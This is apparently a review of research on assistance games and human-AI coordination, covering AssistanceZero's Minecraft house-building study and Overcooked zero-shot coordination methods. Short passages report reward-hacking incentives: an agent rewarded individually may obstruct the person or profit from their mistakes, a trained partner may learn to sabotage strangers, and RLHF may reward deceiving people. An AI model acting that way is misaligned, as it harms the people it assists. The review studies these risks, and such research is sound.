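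A more accurate human model does not always improve the agent's inferences. Milli and Dragan tried a model that mixed literal and pedagogic behaviour. It predicted the participants' moves far better than either pure model, but the agent's guesses about the reward got no better. This can happen because Bayes' rule uses only the ratio between the probabilities of an action under different goals. In the example of the broken block, likelihoods of 5% and 50% lead to the same belief as 1% and 10%. A model's estimates of how often people take an action can therefore be far off and still lead the agent to the right goal, or be nearly right and lead it to the wrong one.

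Milli and Dragan also give a small numerical example, with nine observations and two goals, in which the model that makes better predictions leads to worse inferences about the goal. The example is weaker than it looks, because the better predictor matches the observed frequencies exactly and the inferences are worse only because of the agent's prior. That prior treats the goals as equally common, though one of them lies behind six of the nine observations. With the right prior, the better predictor would also lead to better inferences. Better prediction can still come with worse inference in practice, since real human models are never exact, but when an agent's prior is wrong, the error may come from the prior rather than the human model.

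Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) answer this objection by arguing that, however accurate the human model is, a pragmatic agent responds more to what the person does and so gives the person more control over the outcome. This is true in the block game, where a person who wants A cannot get it from the literal agent when b is 0.2. With the pragmatic agent, each goal has an action that achieves it, whether or not the person has realised this yet.

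This is compatible with the 2019 result, because Milli and Dragan measure how well the agent understands people as they already behave, while Lazarski and Fernández Fisac measure what a person could achieve by choosing well. A person who uses the same agent every day may learn which action gets which result, and then the control is worth having. Someone who meets it once gets the 1.2 points. Neither paper tests whether people do learn this. The 60 participants in the 2019 study gave demonstrations that an agent interpreted afterwards, so they couldn't see it go wrong and try something else, and the 2026 paper has no human participants. On the present evidence, a literal agent looks like the safer default with people who are new to it.

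### Learning over many rounds

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study pairs that interact over T rounds, each worth up to 1 point. In each round, the assistant replies to the person's action and then sees the reward, so it can learn which replies work without a model of the person.

*Assistance regret* measures how well a person and an agent learn as a pair. It is α times the total that the best fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned over all T rounds, minus what the person and agent actually earned. For example, if α = 1 − 1/e (about 0.63) and the best fixed pair of policies would have earned 9,000 points in 10,000 rounds, the target is about 5,689 points. A person and agent who earned 5,000 points would have an assistance regret of about 689.

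The first algorithm limits this regret to a rate of T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. The shortfall per round therefore shrinks as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. The person's algorithm uses the goals seen so far to compute a plan for both parties, then plays only the person's half and leaves the assistant to discover the other half. The assistant keeps a separate learning algorithm for each action the person can take. If the person presses the left button, for example, the algorithm for that button chooses the assistant's response and learns from the reward.

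The assistant has to relearn some things each time the person's plan changes, so the person's algorithm is designed to change its plan rarely, roughly √T times. Standard methods for learning in a world that changes p times have a regret of about √(Tp), which becomes T^(3/4) when p is √T.

The 0.63 limit on assistance games comes from the difficulty of a problem that remains even when one planner controls both parties. Suppose the person has three buttons and the assistant can cook fifty dishes, each of which satisfies some of the person's possible cravings. The assistant can respond to the buttons with at most three different dishes, so the planner has to pick the three that together satisfy the most cravings. This is the *maximum coverage* problem, and computer scientists have known since 1998 that guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e (about 0.63) of the best possible coverage is NP-hard.

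Unlike the factor, the rate can be improved. In the second algorithm, the parties agree before the game on a random string of the person's actions and on a codebook for the assistant's policies. When the plan changes, the person plays the string as an alarm and then spells out the new policy. If each party has ten available actions and the game lasts 10,000 rounds, the alarm takes 8 actions and spelling out the policy takes another 10. The chance that the alarm ever goes off by accident is at most 1 in 10,000. The assistant no longer has to relearn anything by trial and error, and the regret falls to about √T, the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors. Halving the shortfall per round now takes only four times as many rounds.

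A person would probably not enter an 18-action code each time they changed their mind about how to use an assistant. Even the first algorithm requires the person to know the reward for every combination of actions, compute a joint plan and stick to it while the assistant is still getting its half wrong. The guarantee also requires the sequence of goals to be fixed in advance. It fails if the goals can depend on what the pair does, as when someone goes off a dish as soon as the assistant learns to make it. With ten goals and nine signals, goals chosen in response to the pair's actions can limit any pair to succeeding in half the rounds on average, even though some fixed pair would have succeeded in at least nine out of ten.

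The guarantee also takes many rounds to become useful. With ten actions each, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on the first algorithm's regret is at least 100 × T^(3/4), where T is the number of rounds. This is more than the pair could earn until T reaches 100 million. The algorithm may do much better than its bound, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say the bound may grow faster than necessary with the number of actions. For now, the result is best read as a proof that two programs can, in principle, learn efficiently together.

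### Adaptive play

A person can do much less than this and still guide an agent, if the agent gives them a way to do so. *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (Isa, Ratliff and Burden, 2025) describes a helper that neither observes the reward nor tries to infer the goal. One intended use is an exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps someone walk. The wearer adjusts their gait to save effort, and the machine can sense the movement but cannot measure the effort directly.

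In a simplified experiment, the person moves a mouse to set a number h, and the helper sets a number m. A circle on the screen has a radius of ½h² + ½m², and the person tries to keep it small. The circle is smallest when h = 0 and m = 0, but the helper can't see it.

Suppose the helper's first guess is that its own best setting is 0.6. In one trial it holds m at 0.6, and the person does best by settling on h = 0, which the helper records as its estimate of the person's best action. In a second trial, the helper ties its setting to the person's, so that m = h + 0.6. Lowering h now lowers m as well, and the circle is smallest at h = −0.3, where m is 0.3. The helper takes 0.3 as its new guess and repeats the two trials. Its next guesses are 0.15 and 0.075, and the error keeps halving. In each round, the helper only gives the person some control over its action and then starts again from where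 the person left it.

Isa and colleagues ran the one-dimensional game with 80 people recruited online, ten for each of eight starting guesses. Each person played ten repetitions of two 10-second trials, and the helper used the average position over the last five seconds. Another 60 people, 20 per version, played games in which the person, the helper or both controlled two numbers. The helper's guesses approached the optimum in all four versions, and in the one-dimensional game they closely followed the simulations.

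The helper's only assumption about the person is that they find the best available action within each trial. The researchers made this assumption more likely to hold by choosing the cost and displaying it continuously, which they describe as a key limitation, and by screening out anyone who failed five times to get near the best position in a practice trial. The number of trials also grows quickly. The two-by-two game needed five trials per repetition, and each trial lasted 25 seconds because people found two dimensions harder. Play took about 21 minutes, compared with a little over three for the simplest version.

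In *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play*, Isa, Burden and Ratliff (2026) prove that a newer version of the method converges for a broad class of smooth costs. The main requirement is the *Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition*, under which the cost can be flat only at its minimum, so the pair can't get stuck on a plateau or in a shallow dip. In a poster on the work, Isa (2026) explains that the person no longer has to find the exact best action each time and can instead improve gradually by their own learning rule while the helper's policy stays fixed. The expected gap to the lowest possible cost then shrinks by at least a constant factor in each round. If the person's actions are noisy, the gap stops shrinking at a floor set by the noise. A helper that responds more strongly to the person learns faster but raises that floor.

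The researchers tested this version with people and with a reinforcement learning agent in the person's role, sharing the task of balancing a pole on a cart. In both cases the task suits the method because the actions vary continuously and the same cost function applies in every round. The method is less suited to a task like placing blocks, where a person with one block left can't show the agent anything by moving it slightly to the left.

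## Can such an agent be trained on a task with very many possible goals?

Most early experiments with assistance games had ten or fewer possible goals, such as which gemstones to collect on a small grid, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block game has two. With so few goals, an agent can keep a separate probability for each. The house-building game has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, so Laidlaw and colleagues needed a more compact way to represent the agent's beliefs about the goal, and a way to plan with them. Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, learns to form these beliefs and plan with them by practising with a simulated person.

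### The building game

The building site is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, and each cell contains either air or one of nine types of block. At each step, a player can do nothing, move in one of six directions, break a block or place one. Placing a block requires choosing a cell and a type, so there are over 20,000 possible actions. But players can only reach nearby cells, and most actions are impossible at any given moment. An episode lasts up to 1,500 steps.

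The blueprints come from an earlier study in which people built whatever house they liked in Minecraft. Laidlaw and colleagues shrank some of the larger houses to fit the grid and kept a separate set for testing. The task is feasible because hardly any of the 10⁴⁰⁰ possible arrangements of blocks would look like a house. If most walls are flat and most roofs are symmetrical, a few blocks reveal a lot about the rest. Someone building a house therefore reveals part of the plan with almost every block, unlike the person in the contrived tasks in Fern and Tadepalli's hardness proof.

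The reward is based on the *edit distance* d(s, θ), the smallest number of place and break actions that would turn the current site s into the blueprint θ. If s′ is the site after both players have acted, the reward for that step is

d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ)

This gives the usual +1 for a correct action and −1 for a wrong one. (The paper prints the two terms in reverse order, which would punish correct actions, but its text makes the intended rule clear.) If the person places a correct block while the agent places a wrong one, the distance doesn't change, so the reward is 0.

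The researchers wrote their own simulator, which runs about 100 times as fast as Minecraft and can connect to the real game when people take part. They gave both players unlimited blocks, so the agent has to help with the house. In another version of the game, players have to collect blocks first, and an agent could be useful just by fetching materials.

### Why PPO learned to do almost nothing

The researchers first tried *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that does not plan by simulating what might happen next. After practising with a human model based on behaviour cloning, the agent gave the simulated person no help.

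The first thing such an agent can learn is not to build. Suppose one in ten of an untrained agent's blocks is correct. The expected reward for placing a block is then 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, while the agent loses nothing by standing still. To do better than standing still, it would have to use the same rewards to learn both what the person is building and how to act on that knowledge.

That stream is very noisy, partly because much of the reward comes from the person's work, which the agent influences only indirectly. A correct block from the person can cancel the penalty for the agent's mistake, as in the example above, and a sensible guess about the house can be wrong. These effects add up over a long episode. Laidlaw and colleagues think this is why agents trained with PPO learned to build little or nothing.

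They then tried to reduce the noise by rewarding the agent only for its own place and break actions. They also added a training term that encouraged it to choose the right type of block. Removing the network's memory surprisingly helped a little. The best version built 7.2% of the house.

Laidlaw and colleagues warned that rewarding the agent only for its own actions could be dangerous, because the agent may gain by getting in the person's way. Suppose the person is about to place a correct block. With a shared reward, the pair earns the same point whoever places it, so the agent should usually do something else. An agent rewarded individually earns the point only if it places the block before the person does.

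The agent could also gain reward from the person's mistakes. When the person places a wrong block and the agent breaks it, the shared reward is −1 + 1 = 0. If the reward counts only the agent's actions, the agent gets a point for the repair and loses nothing for the mistake, so it has no reason to prevent the mistake. An agent that builds 7% of a house poses little threat, but a more capable agent with the same reward might be dangerous.

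The researchers also trained the PPO network to predict the blueprint as an extra task. Adding this to the best version reduced the agent's share of the house from 7.2% to 2.8%. Learning to predict the goal was evidently not enough without a good way to use the prediction.

### How AssistanceZero plans

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. AlphaZero chooses moves by *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates many possible continuations and explores the promising ones more deeply. The rules of chess determine where each move leads, but in the building game the next state also depends on what the person does, and the reward depends on a blueprint the agent cannot see. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict the person's actions and the reward.

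The network takes in the history of the episode and has four outputs:

- The *policy* output gives a probability for each action the agent could take.
- The *value* output estimates how much reward the pair will earn from here on.
- The *goal* output gives, for each cell, the probability of each block type in the blueprint.
- The *human action* output gives a probability for each action the person might take next.

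The goal output represents the agent's belief compactly, as 11,000 probabilities, one for each of ten possible contents in each of 1,100 cells. It leaves out how the cells are related. For example, if the walls are equally likely to be three or four blocks high, each wall cell in the fourth row gets a probability of 0.5, which would also fit a house with half of that row missing. This doesn't affect the expected reward for the next block, because the score adds up cell by cell. When the person breaks one block in the row, the network predicts every cell again, so it can lower the probability of the whole row at once.

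To choose an action during training, the agent runs 100 simulations from the current state. In each one, the search repeatedly selects the agent's action with the highest score,

Q + c · π · √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average result of earlier simulations that took this action, scaled to between 0 and 1. The policy output supplies π. The search has tried this action n times and all actions N times in total, and c sets how strongly it favours actions it has tried less often. AssistanceZero uses c = 1.

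For example, suppose that after 16 simulations the search has tried placing a roof block 11 times and digging 5 times. Placing has an average of 0.6 and a policy probability of 0.2, so its score is 0.6 + 0.2 × 4/12, or about 0.67. Digging has an average of 0.4 but a policy probability of 0.5, so its score is 0.4 + 0.5 × 4/6, or about 0.73. The search tries digging next because its score is higher.

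After selecting an action for the agent, the search draws an action for the person from the human action output. It then works out the new state of the site and uses the goal output to estimate the reward. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation it has not reached before, where the value output estimates the remaining reward. The search uses the result to update the averages for all the actions that led there. After the last simulation, the agent favours the actions that the search tried most often.

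The search has to estimate reward differently for the person's actions and the agent's. The person knows the blueprint, so when they place a block, that is evidence the block belongs there. The search therefore scores the person's simulated action with the belief the agent would have after seeing it. The agent's own action reveals nothing new about the blueprint, so the search can score it with the agent's current belief. This gives the same estimate on average as using the later belief for both, but with less random variation.

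### What the network learns from

Because the training algorithm has the blueprint, goal prediction is an ordinary supervised learning problem, where the algorithm can compare the network's prediction for every cell with the correct answer. The full loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, has five terms:

| Term | What it encourages | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the search's action probabilities and the policy output | Choosing good actions without searching | 1 |
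| Squared error of the value output | Predicting the reward the pair went on to earn | 0.01 |
| −log of the probability given to the true blueprint | Predicting the goal | 3 |
| Difference between the network's new and earlier goal predictions | Keeping goal predictions stable | Rises from 0 to 30 |
| −log of the probability given to the person's actual action | Predicting the person | 1 |

The two differences are Kullback–Leibler divergences, which are zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and larger the more the sets differ. Because they use logarithms, confident mistakes get a large penalty. The penalty is about 0.1 if the network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, but about 4.6 if that probability is 0.01.

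The researchers added the fourth term because the network tended to overfit its goal predictions to the houses it had seen most recently. In a small test without this term, the agent's share of the building fell from 25% to 18%, though the margins of error overlap. Memory mattered much more, as an AssistanceZero agent without it contributed nothing.

Training alternates between playing and updating the network. In each of 500 rounds, the agent plays 64 steps in each of 256 parallel games, which comes to about 8.2 million steps in all. These are the results on houses from the test set, with the same cloned human model as in the PPO experiments:

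| Agent | House completed | Simulated person's place and break actions | Share built by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

After training, AssistanceZero does just as well if it skips the search and acts directly on the policy output. So its advantage over PPO does not come from using more computing time on each decision. The search seems to matter because it gives the network better actions to learn from.

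### Choosing a human model

An agent that works well with one program may not work well with people. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compared eight human models of three kinds.

Two were *reward-based*, trained with PPO and AlphaZero to build the house from the blueprint as well as they could. Three used behaviour cloning on recordings of 18 episodes with five people. In half of the episodes the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced Minecraft player helped without seeing the blueprint. One clone learned from the solo episodes, one from the assisted ones and one from both.

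The last three used *piKL*, which combines cloning with planning. It runs a tree search for actions that earn reward, using a clone's predictions to guide the search towards actions a person would plausibly take. The researchers made one piKL model from each clone.

The table compares the models on their predictions of what people building alone would do and on how much of a house each completes alone. For the last two kinds of model, it shows the version based on all 18 episodes.

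| Human model | Prediction error | After 3 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning | 1.89 | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 80% | 95% |

The prediction error is the cross-entropy, the average of −log of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual action. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, an error of 1.89 corresponds to a typical probability of about 15%, which is quite good with thousands of actions to choose from. For the PPO model, the typical probability is about 1 in 200,000.

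The reward-based models build much faster than people. The clones predict people best but build too slowly, probably because their errors compound. A small mistake leads to a situation unlike the recordings, which makes the clone's next prediction more likely to be wrong too. The planning in piKL corrects for this but makes the predictions slightly less accurate.

piKL matches people's building speed partly because of tuning. One setting controls how closely the search follows the clone, and the researchers tried three values. At the lowest, the model completed 39% of the house in three minutes, and at the highest it completed 21%. They chose the middle value because the model then predicted people fairly well and built at about their speed.

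The researchers trained an AssistanceZero agent with each of the eight human models and tested each agent with all eight. The agents trained with piKL did best overall, and those trained with the reward-based models did worst. So the model that predicted people most accurately was not the best one to train with, at least by this test. But the test used only simulated people, three of them piKL models, so it can't fully show which agent real people would prefer.

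The piKL model also represents teamwork in a limited way, because its planning assumes that the other player will do nothing. The planning part behaves like the literal person described in the previous section, who never places a block just to inform the agent. Any teaching by the simulated person has to come from habits in the recordings.

### Imitation or practice

The main comparison was between the agent trained with the combined piKL model and two agents that learned by imitation, roughly as language-model assistants do early in training.

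The *pretrained* agent works like code autocomplete, acting when it predicts the person's next action with high confidence. To make it, the researchers had the combined clone build 10,000 houses, removed the blueprints from the data, and trained a network to predict the builder's actions. For *supervised fine-tuning*, they trained this network further to imitate the experienced player in the assisted recordings, and tried 540 combinations of training settings to find the best one.

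These are the results with the piKL human model:

| Agent | House completed | Simulated person's place and break actions | Share built by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero saves the simulated person about 66 actions, and fine-tuning saves about 4. The margin is wider for AssistanceZero (±11 actions) than for the others (±4), but the gap between the two methods is far larger than that. These action counts are not comparable with those in the earlier table, because this simulated person builds more of the house.

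The comparison gives practice one advantage over imitation. The fine-tuned agent had nine recorded episodes of expert help to learn from, while AssistanceZero had millions of steps of practice and a blueprint to check its predictions against. More recordings might have made the fine-tuned agent much better. But expert help is expensive to record, and one of the main attractions of an assistance game is that the agent can practise without it.

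Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with a full RLHF agent. In RLHF for language models, people compare two responses. The equivalent for an assistant like AssistanceZero would be comparing two single actions, but more than half of its actions are usually movements, and it is hard to say whether moving left was more helpful than moving up. The researchers also point out that fine-tuning alone often brings language models close to the performance of RLHF.

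That is a reasonable excuse for leaving out the comparison, but the experiments do not test one of the paper's main arguments for assistance games, which is that they remove RLHF's incentive to deceive people. The experiments include no RLHF agent to compare against, and the person can see every block, so an agent could hide little from them.

### The study with real people

Sixteen people took part in the human study, each with a different house from the test set. Laidlaw and colleagues report that none of the assistants had seen these houses before. Participants first built their house alone for practice. They then built it four more times: alone, with the fine-tuned agent, with AssistanceZero, and with an experienced human player who could not see the blueprint.

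People get faster at building a house they have already built, so the researchers varied the order of the conditions using a Latin square, in which each condition appears equally often in each of the four positions. Participants did not know which assistant they were working with. AssistanceZero ran only 20 simulations per decision so that it could keep up with the game.

Participants rated each assistant's helpfulness from 1 to 5. The averages, with 90% confidence intervals, were:

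| Assistant | Helpfulness |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned agent | 1.7 ± 0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 ± 0.4 |
| Human expert | 4.0 ± 0.5 |

Participants also needed significantly fewer place and break actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone (p < 0.05, one-sided test). The agent showed two behaviours that nobody had programmed. It learned from corrections, as with the walls that were too tall, and participants commented that this impressed them. It also watched a participant start a roof and then continued it while the participant worked on a different part of the house.

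Laidlaw and colleagues say in one place that the agent's ratings were nearly as high as the expert's, and in another that there was a sizeable gap. The second description seems fairer, because the agent got about 60% of the way from the fine-tuned agent's rating to the expert's. Still, it was useful to real people, even though it had practised only with a simulated person based on recordings of five people.

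The study is small, and its main measure counts only placing and breaking, so it would miss time that a participant spent walking around the agent or waiting to see what it would do. The task is also unusually clear, because participants could see exactly what to build and the blueprint never changed. They could not tell the agent anything in words, and it could not ask them questions. A language-model assistant needs to handle both, and the researchers' plan for training one this way is still a proposal.

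### Later work

As of October 2026, no independent replication of these results appears to have been published, although the code and trained models are public. *MindZero* (2026) studies a related problem on a much smaller scale. A simulated person wants to put together two blocks of particular colours on a grid, and the helper has to come up with its own list of possible goals as it watches. The helper is scored on how much faster the person finishes with its help. It can lose a lot of time by committing too early to the wrong goal, but if it waits too long, there is little left to do.

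The most direct extension came from Gensyn, a company that runs a shared computing network for machine learning. Its *Introducing BlockAssist* describes a Minecraft assistant that follows the AssistanceZero setup but retrains on recordings of its user after each episode. This could help if one human model does not suit everyone. The announcement gives no measurements, and *BlockAssist (Paused)* says that Gensyn no longer maintains the program.

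Gensyn also tried the idea on programming exercises. In *Introducing CodeAssist*, a small model learns when and how to help by observing which lines the user keeps, corrects or deletes, while a language model that stays fixed writes the code. Gensyn presents this as more reliable than asking people for ratings, but keeping a line is also a form of approval, and a user may keep a line because they haven't noticed the bug in it. CodeAssist can run tests on the finished solution, which would be a better measure of success, but the announcement only describes training from the user's edits. It reports no measured results, and Gensyn now lists CodeAssist among its discontinued products.

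## How does an agent learn to work with people it has never met?

AssistanceZero had to find out what its partner wanted. In the kitchen game that Carroll and colleagues based on Overcooked, both cooks know that soup earns points, so the agent has to learn how its partner works instead. This is still hard if the two have never played together, a problem researchers call *zero-shot coordination*. The agent trains without its eventual partner, and the two then have to cooperate from the first move.

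Suppose two cooks in a game share a kitchen with a counter in the middle and a narrow path around it. Each chooses to walk clockwise or counterclockwise. They earn 1 point if they choose the same direction, but collide and earn nothing if they choose opposite directions.

| | Partner goes clockwise | Partner goes anticlockwise |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goes clockwise | 1 | 0 |
| Agent goes anticlockwise | 0 | 1 |

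In self-play, an agent learns this game with a copy of itself as its partner. By chance, its untrained network might go clockwise 55% of the time, so going clockwise scores 0.55 on average and going anticlockwise scores 0.45. Training therefore makes clockwise more likely, which raises its average score further, until the agent always goes clockwise. A second agent that started at 45% would end up always going anticlockwise. Each agent gets a perfect score with its own copy, but the two collide every time they play together.

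Each agent has learned a convention, and the designers can't tell from its self-play score that a newcomer might follow a different one. In larger games, the conventions can also be hard for people to understand. In the card game Hanabi, for example, players can't see their own cards and give each other hints about them. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned the game together and used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was safe to play.

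### The cooking game

Overcooked has become the standard test for this problem. In the 2019 version, each cook can move in four directions, wait, or interact with whatever is in front of them, such as a pot or a stack of dishes. A pot of three onions takes 20 time steps to cook. The original five layouts are:

- *Cramped Room*, a small shared space where the cooks easily bump into each other
- *Asymmetric Advantages*, where each cook has their own area and is better placed for some jobs than for others
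- *Coordination Ring*, a loop like the one in the game above
- *Forced Coordination*, where a barrier separates the cooks and neither can make and serve a soup alone
- *Counter Circuit*, where passing onions across the central counter is quicker than carrying them around it

Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people on each layout. They used half of the recordings to make a clone for training and the other half to make one for testing. Agents trained by self-play did very well when paired with themselves and much worse with the test clone. The test clone's mistakes explain only part of the drop, because an agent trained with the test clone did far better with it.

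They then recruited 60 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks. Each person played all five layouts with one kind of agent. On three layouts, the agent trained with a cloned human scored higher than both kinds of agent trained only with other agents. On the other two, it scored about the same as the better of them. Overall, its advantage over each was statistically significant, although smaller than in simulation.

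The self-play agents failed in much the way the two-choice game suggests. In Coordination Ring, they usually acted as if everyone would travel in one direction during a given part of the task. People had no such preference, so the agents kept colliding with them until the people gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages, the agents used only the top pot, so they waited there while the person filled the bottom one.

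People also learned during the game. In Cramped Room, the agents kept to one route to the serving hatch even when someone was standing in it, and people worked out that they should keep clear. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the gap between the agents was smaller with real people than with the test clone because the clone could not adapt in the same way.

They also considered another explanation for their results. The cloned human behaves more randomly than a trained agent, so practising with it may help because it exposes the agent to more situations, not because the clone resembles a person. They thought this unlikely, but much later work has tried to get the benefit of varied practice without recording people.

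### Relabelling the game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) presents a method meant to remove arbitrary conventions from self-play. The method uses a game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling its states and actions that leave everything important unchanged. For example, swapping "clockwise" and "anticlockwise" is a symmetry of the two-choice game.

Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest expected reward J(π₁, π₂). *Other-play* instead maximises the average of

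J(π₁, φ(π₂))

over every symmetry φ, where φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after relabelling. In practice, each agent sees its own randomly relabelled version of the game in every training episode. An agent can't rely on both players choosing the lever called "number 3" if the label means something different to each of them.

In an example from Hu and colleagues, two strangers each choose one of ten levers and are paid only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, and two agents from separate training runs usually settle on different ones. If each agent's lever is random among the nine, such pairs average 1/9 of a point, or about 0.11. Agents trained by other-play choose the tenth lever, because it is the only one a stranger can identify from the payoffs, and both get 0.9.

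Other-play helps only if some option stands out. In the two-choice game, every pair of policies averages 0.5 under other-play, since half of the relabellings turn a match into a collision. Hu and colleagues prove that other-play is the best response to a partner whose designers also used it, but people are not trained that way. People often coordinate through shared associations, such as a famous meeting place, and other-play excludes these by design. Even so, Hu and colleagues report that other-play agents scored higher in Hanabi with independently trained agents and, in preliminary tests, with people.

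The designer also needs to know the game's symmetries, which are computationally hard to find. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) avoids this requirement by training a chain of players, all at the same time, with each responding to the one below. The paper reports competitive results in Hanabi, including when paired with a program built to play like a person.

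### A pool of practice partners

Other-play tries to find a policy that suits strangers without having met any. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, let the agent meet many of them. Their method, *Fictitious Co-Play* (FCP), has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different random starting point. Save three copies of each: one before any training, one when it reaches half of its final score, and one at the end.
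2. Stop all 96 saved partners from learning any more. Train a new agent to earn as much as possible with partners drawn at random from this pool.

The different starting points produce different conventions, and the saved copies add different levels of skill without extra training. Separate training matters because agents that practise with each other tend to end up playing alike.

Because the partners cannot change, the new agent has to adapt to them. Suppose the two-choice game lasts ten rounds, and half of the practice partners always go clockwise and half always go anticlockwise. An agent that always goes clockwise averages 5 points, while one that guesses in the first round and then copies its partner averages 9.5. The FCP agent's network has a memory, so it can learn such a rule. The rule is less reliable with a person, who may also be adapting, because two cooks who both switch direction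 after a collision will collide again.

Strouse and colleagues tested what the saved copies contribute by removing all but the fully trained partners from the pool. The table shows the average number of soups delivered per game, over five layouts, with three kinds of simulated partner:

| Test partner | Full pool | Only fully trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| Clone of human players | 10.6 | 4.7 |
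| New self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Adding partners with different network designs to the full pool did not improve performance. Including partners of different skill levels evidently matters a great deal, even when the test partner is a model trained to imitate real people.

The researchers then had 114 people recruited online play with each kind of agent. The FCP agent scored significantly higher than agents trained by self-play, in a population that learned together, or with a cloned human, and people strongly preferred it as a partner. The comparison with the cloned human does not fully show how useful human data is for training, because each training clone learned from half of five recorded games per layout, compared with half of about 16 in the 2019 study. However, Strouse and colleagues say their clones performed comparably to the earlier ones, better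 on three layouts and worse on two.

A pool of practice partners can still leave out something that real people do. FCP produced the agent that spoiled the tomato soups in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*. Its practice partners had all learned to maximise the score, so none had insisted on tomatoes when onions were quicker. *Hidden-utility self-play* (HSP) instead gives the practice partners private preferences of this kind.

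*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) introduces CoMeDi, a method that searches directly for new conventions by training each partner to do well with itself and badly with the partners already in the pool. A partner trained this way may learn to sabotage the game whenever it detects a stranger, so the method adds a training term to discourage this. In a study with people, CoMeDi was the only agent tested that did better than an expert human partner, who averaged 3.25 (p = 0.045). People also followed several conventions, and the one that ordinary self-play finds worked well in only 50% of the situations where the convention mattered.

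Researchers can also generate partners that nobody has trained individually. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trains a network to summarise recorded play as a short list of numbers and to turn the list back into a way of playing. Choosing new numbers gives a new partner, perhaps one whose habits lie between those of two recorded players. The network can learn first from simulated players and then from a small set of human games (the researchers assume 20 to 50). Researchers can therefore use human recordings that are too few to cover everyone's habits on their own.

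### New partners or new kitchens

Each of these agents usually trains and plays in one kitchen. Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that self-play might work better if one agent had to cook in many kitchens. A memorised route is useless when the pots have moved, so the agent might have to learn more general habits, such as walking around a partner who is in the way.

Kunal Jha and colleagues tested this in 2025 with *cross-environment cooperation* (CEC), in which a program keeps generating new kitchens while an agent trains by self-play. According to *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), this was enough to produce agents that worked well with people despite having practised only with themselves.

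But new surroundings do not remove every arbitrary choice. Zhang and colleagues show this with a version of the two-choice game in which the goals can move. Two agents on a grid have to reach the same one of two goals and stay there. Self-play and FCP agents that trained with fixed goals failed when the goals moved. CEC agents coped with new locations but did worse with an agent from another training run, presumably because each run had developed its own way of choosing a goal.

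Zhang and colleagues propose *cross-environment co-play* (CECP), which varies both the kitchen and the partner. First, several agents train separately by self-play, each in a wide range of generated kitchens. The researchers save early, middle and late copies of six of these agents, as in FCP. A new agent then trains with the 18 copies as partners, also in changing kitchens. In the game with two goals, CEC earned about half as much as CECP when both the locations and the partner were new.

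The new agent also has to predict what the kitchen will look like after the next step. It can't do this well without anticipating its partner's move, and removing the prediction task clearly lowered its scores with unfamiliar agents. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the agent holds an onion, the upper pot contains two onions and the right-hand pot contains one. With a skilled partner, the agent tends to use the right-hand pot, which is nearer, because the partner will probably bring the third onion. With a poorly trained partner, it tends to fill the upper pot so that at least one soup starts cooking.

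In the human study, 73 people played a 200-step game with CECP and with each of five other agents. The two test kitchens were new to CECP and CEC, but the other four agents had trained in them. CECP still scored significantly higher on average than all five, and people found it more adaptable and less frustrating.

CECP's success probably depends more on the combination of partners and kitchens than on the variety of the partners alone. On the researchers' measure of how differently partners act in the same situation, CECP's pool scored lowest, at 0.30, compared with 0.31 for FCP and 0.43 for CoMeDi. However, this measure covers only the original five layouts.

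### Blocking part of the game

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, get some of the same variety without building new kitchens. They train partners to avoid certain states of the game. A partner that loses points for being on the left side of a loop, for example, will learn to use the right side. The simplest version of the partner's training reward is

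R − α if the next state is blocked, and R otherwise

where R is the usual reward and α is the size of the penalty. The version used in the experiments penalises states more the closer they are to a blocked one. The main agent trains half the time with copies of itself and half the time with these partners. It receives the usual reward and doesn't know what its partner is avoiding.

Blocking the wrong state can make a partner useless. For example, an agent learns little from practising with a partner that must avoid picking up dishes. The training program therefore estimates ΔV, the reward lost by blocking a state, and chooses which states to block with probability proportional to exp(−βΔV). It starts with β = 0, which makes every state equally likely, and raises β to 1 during training so that states with a high ΔV are blocked less often.

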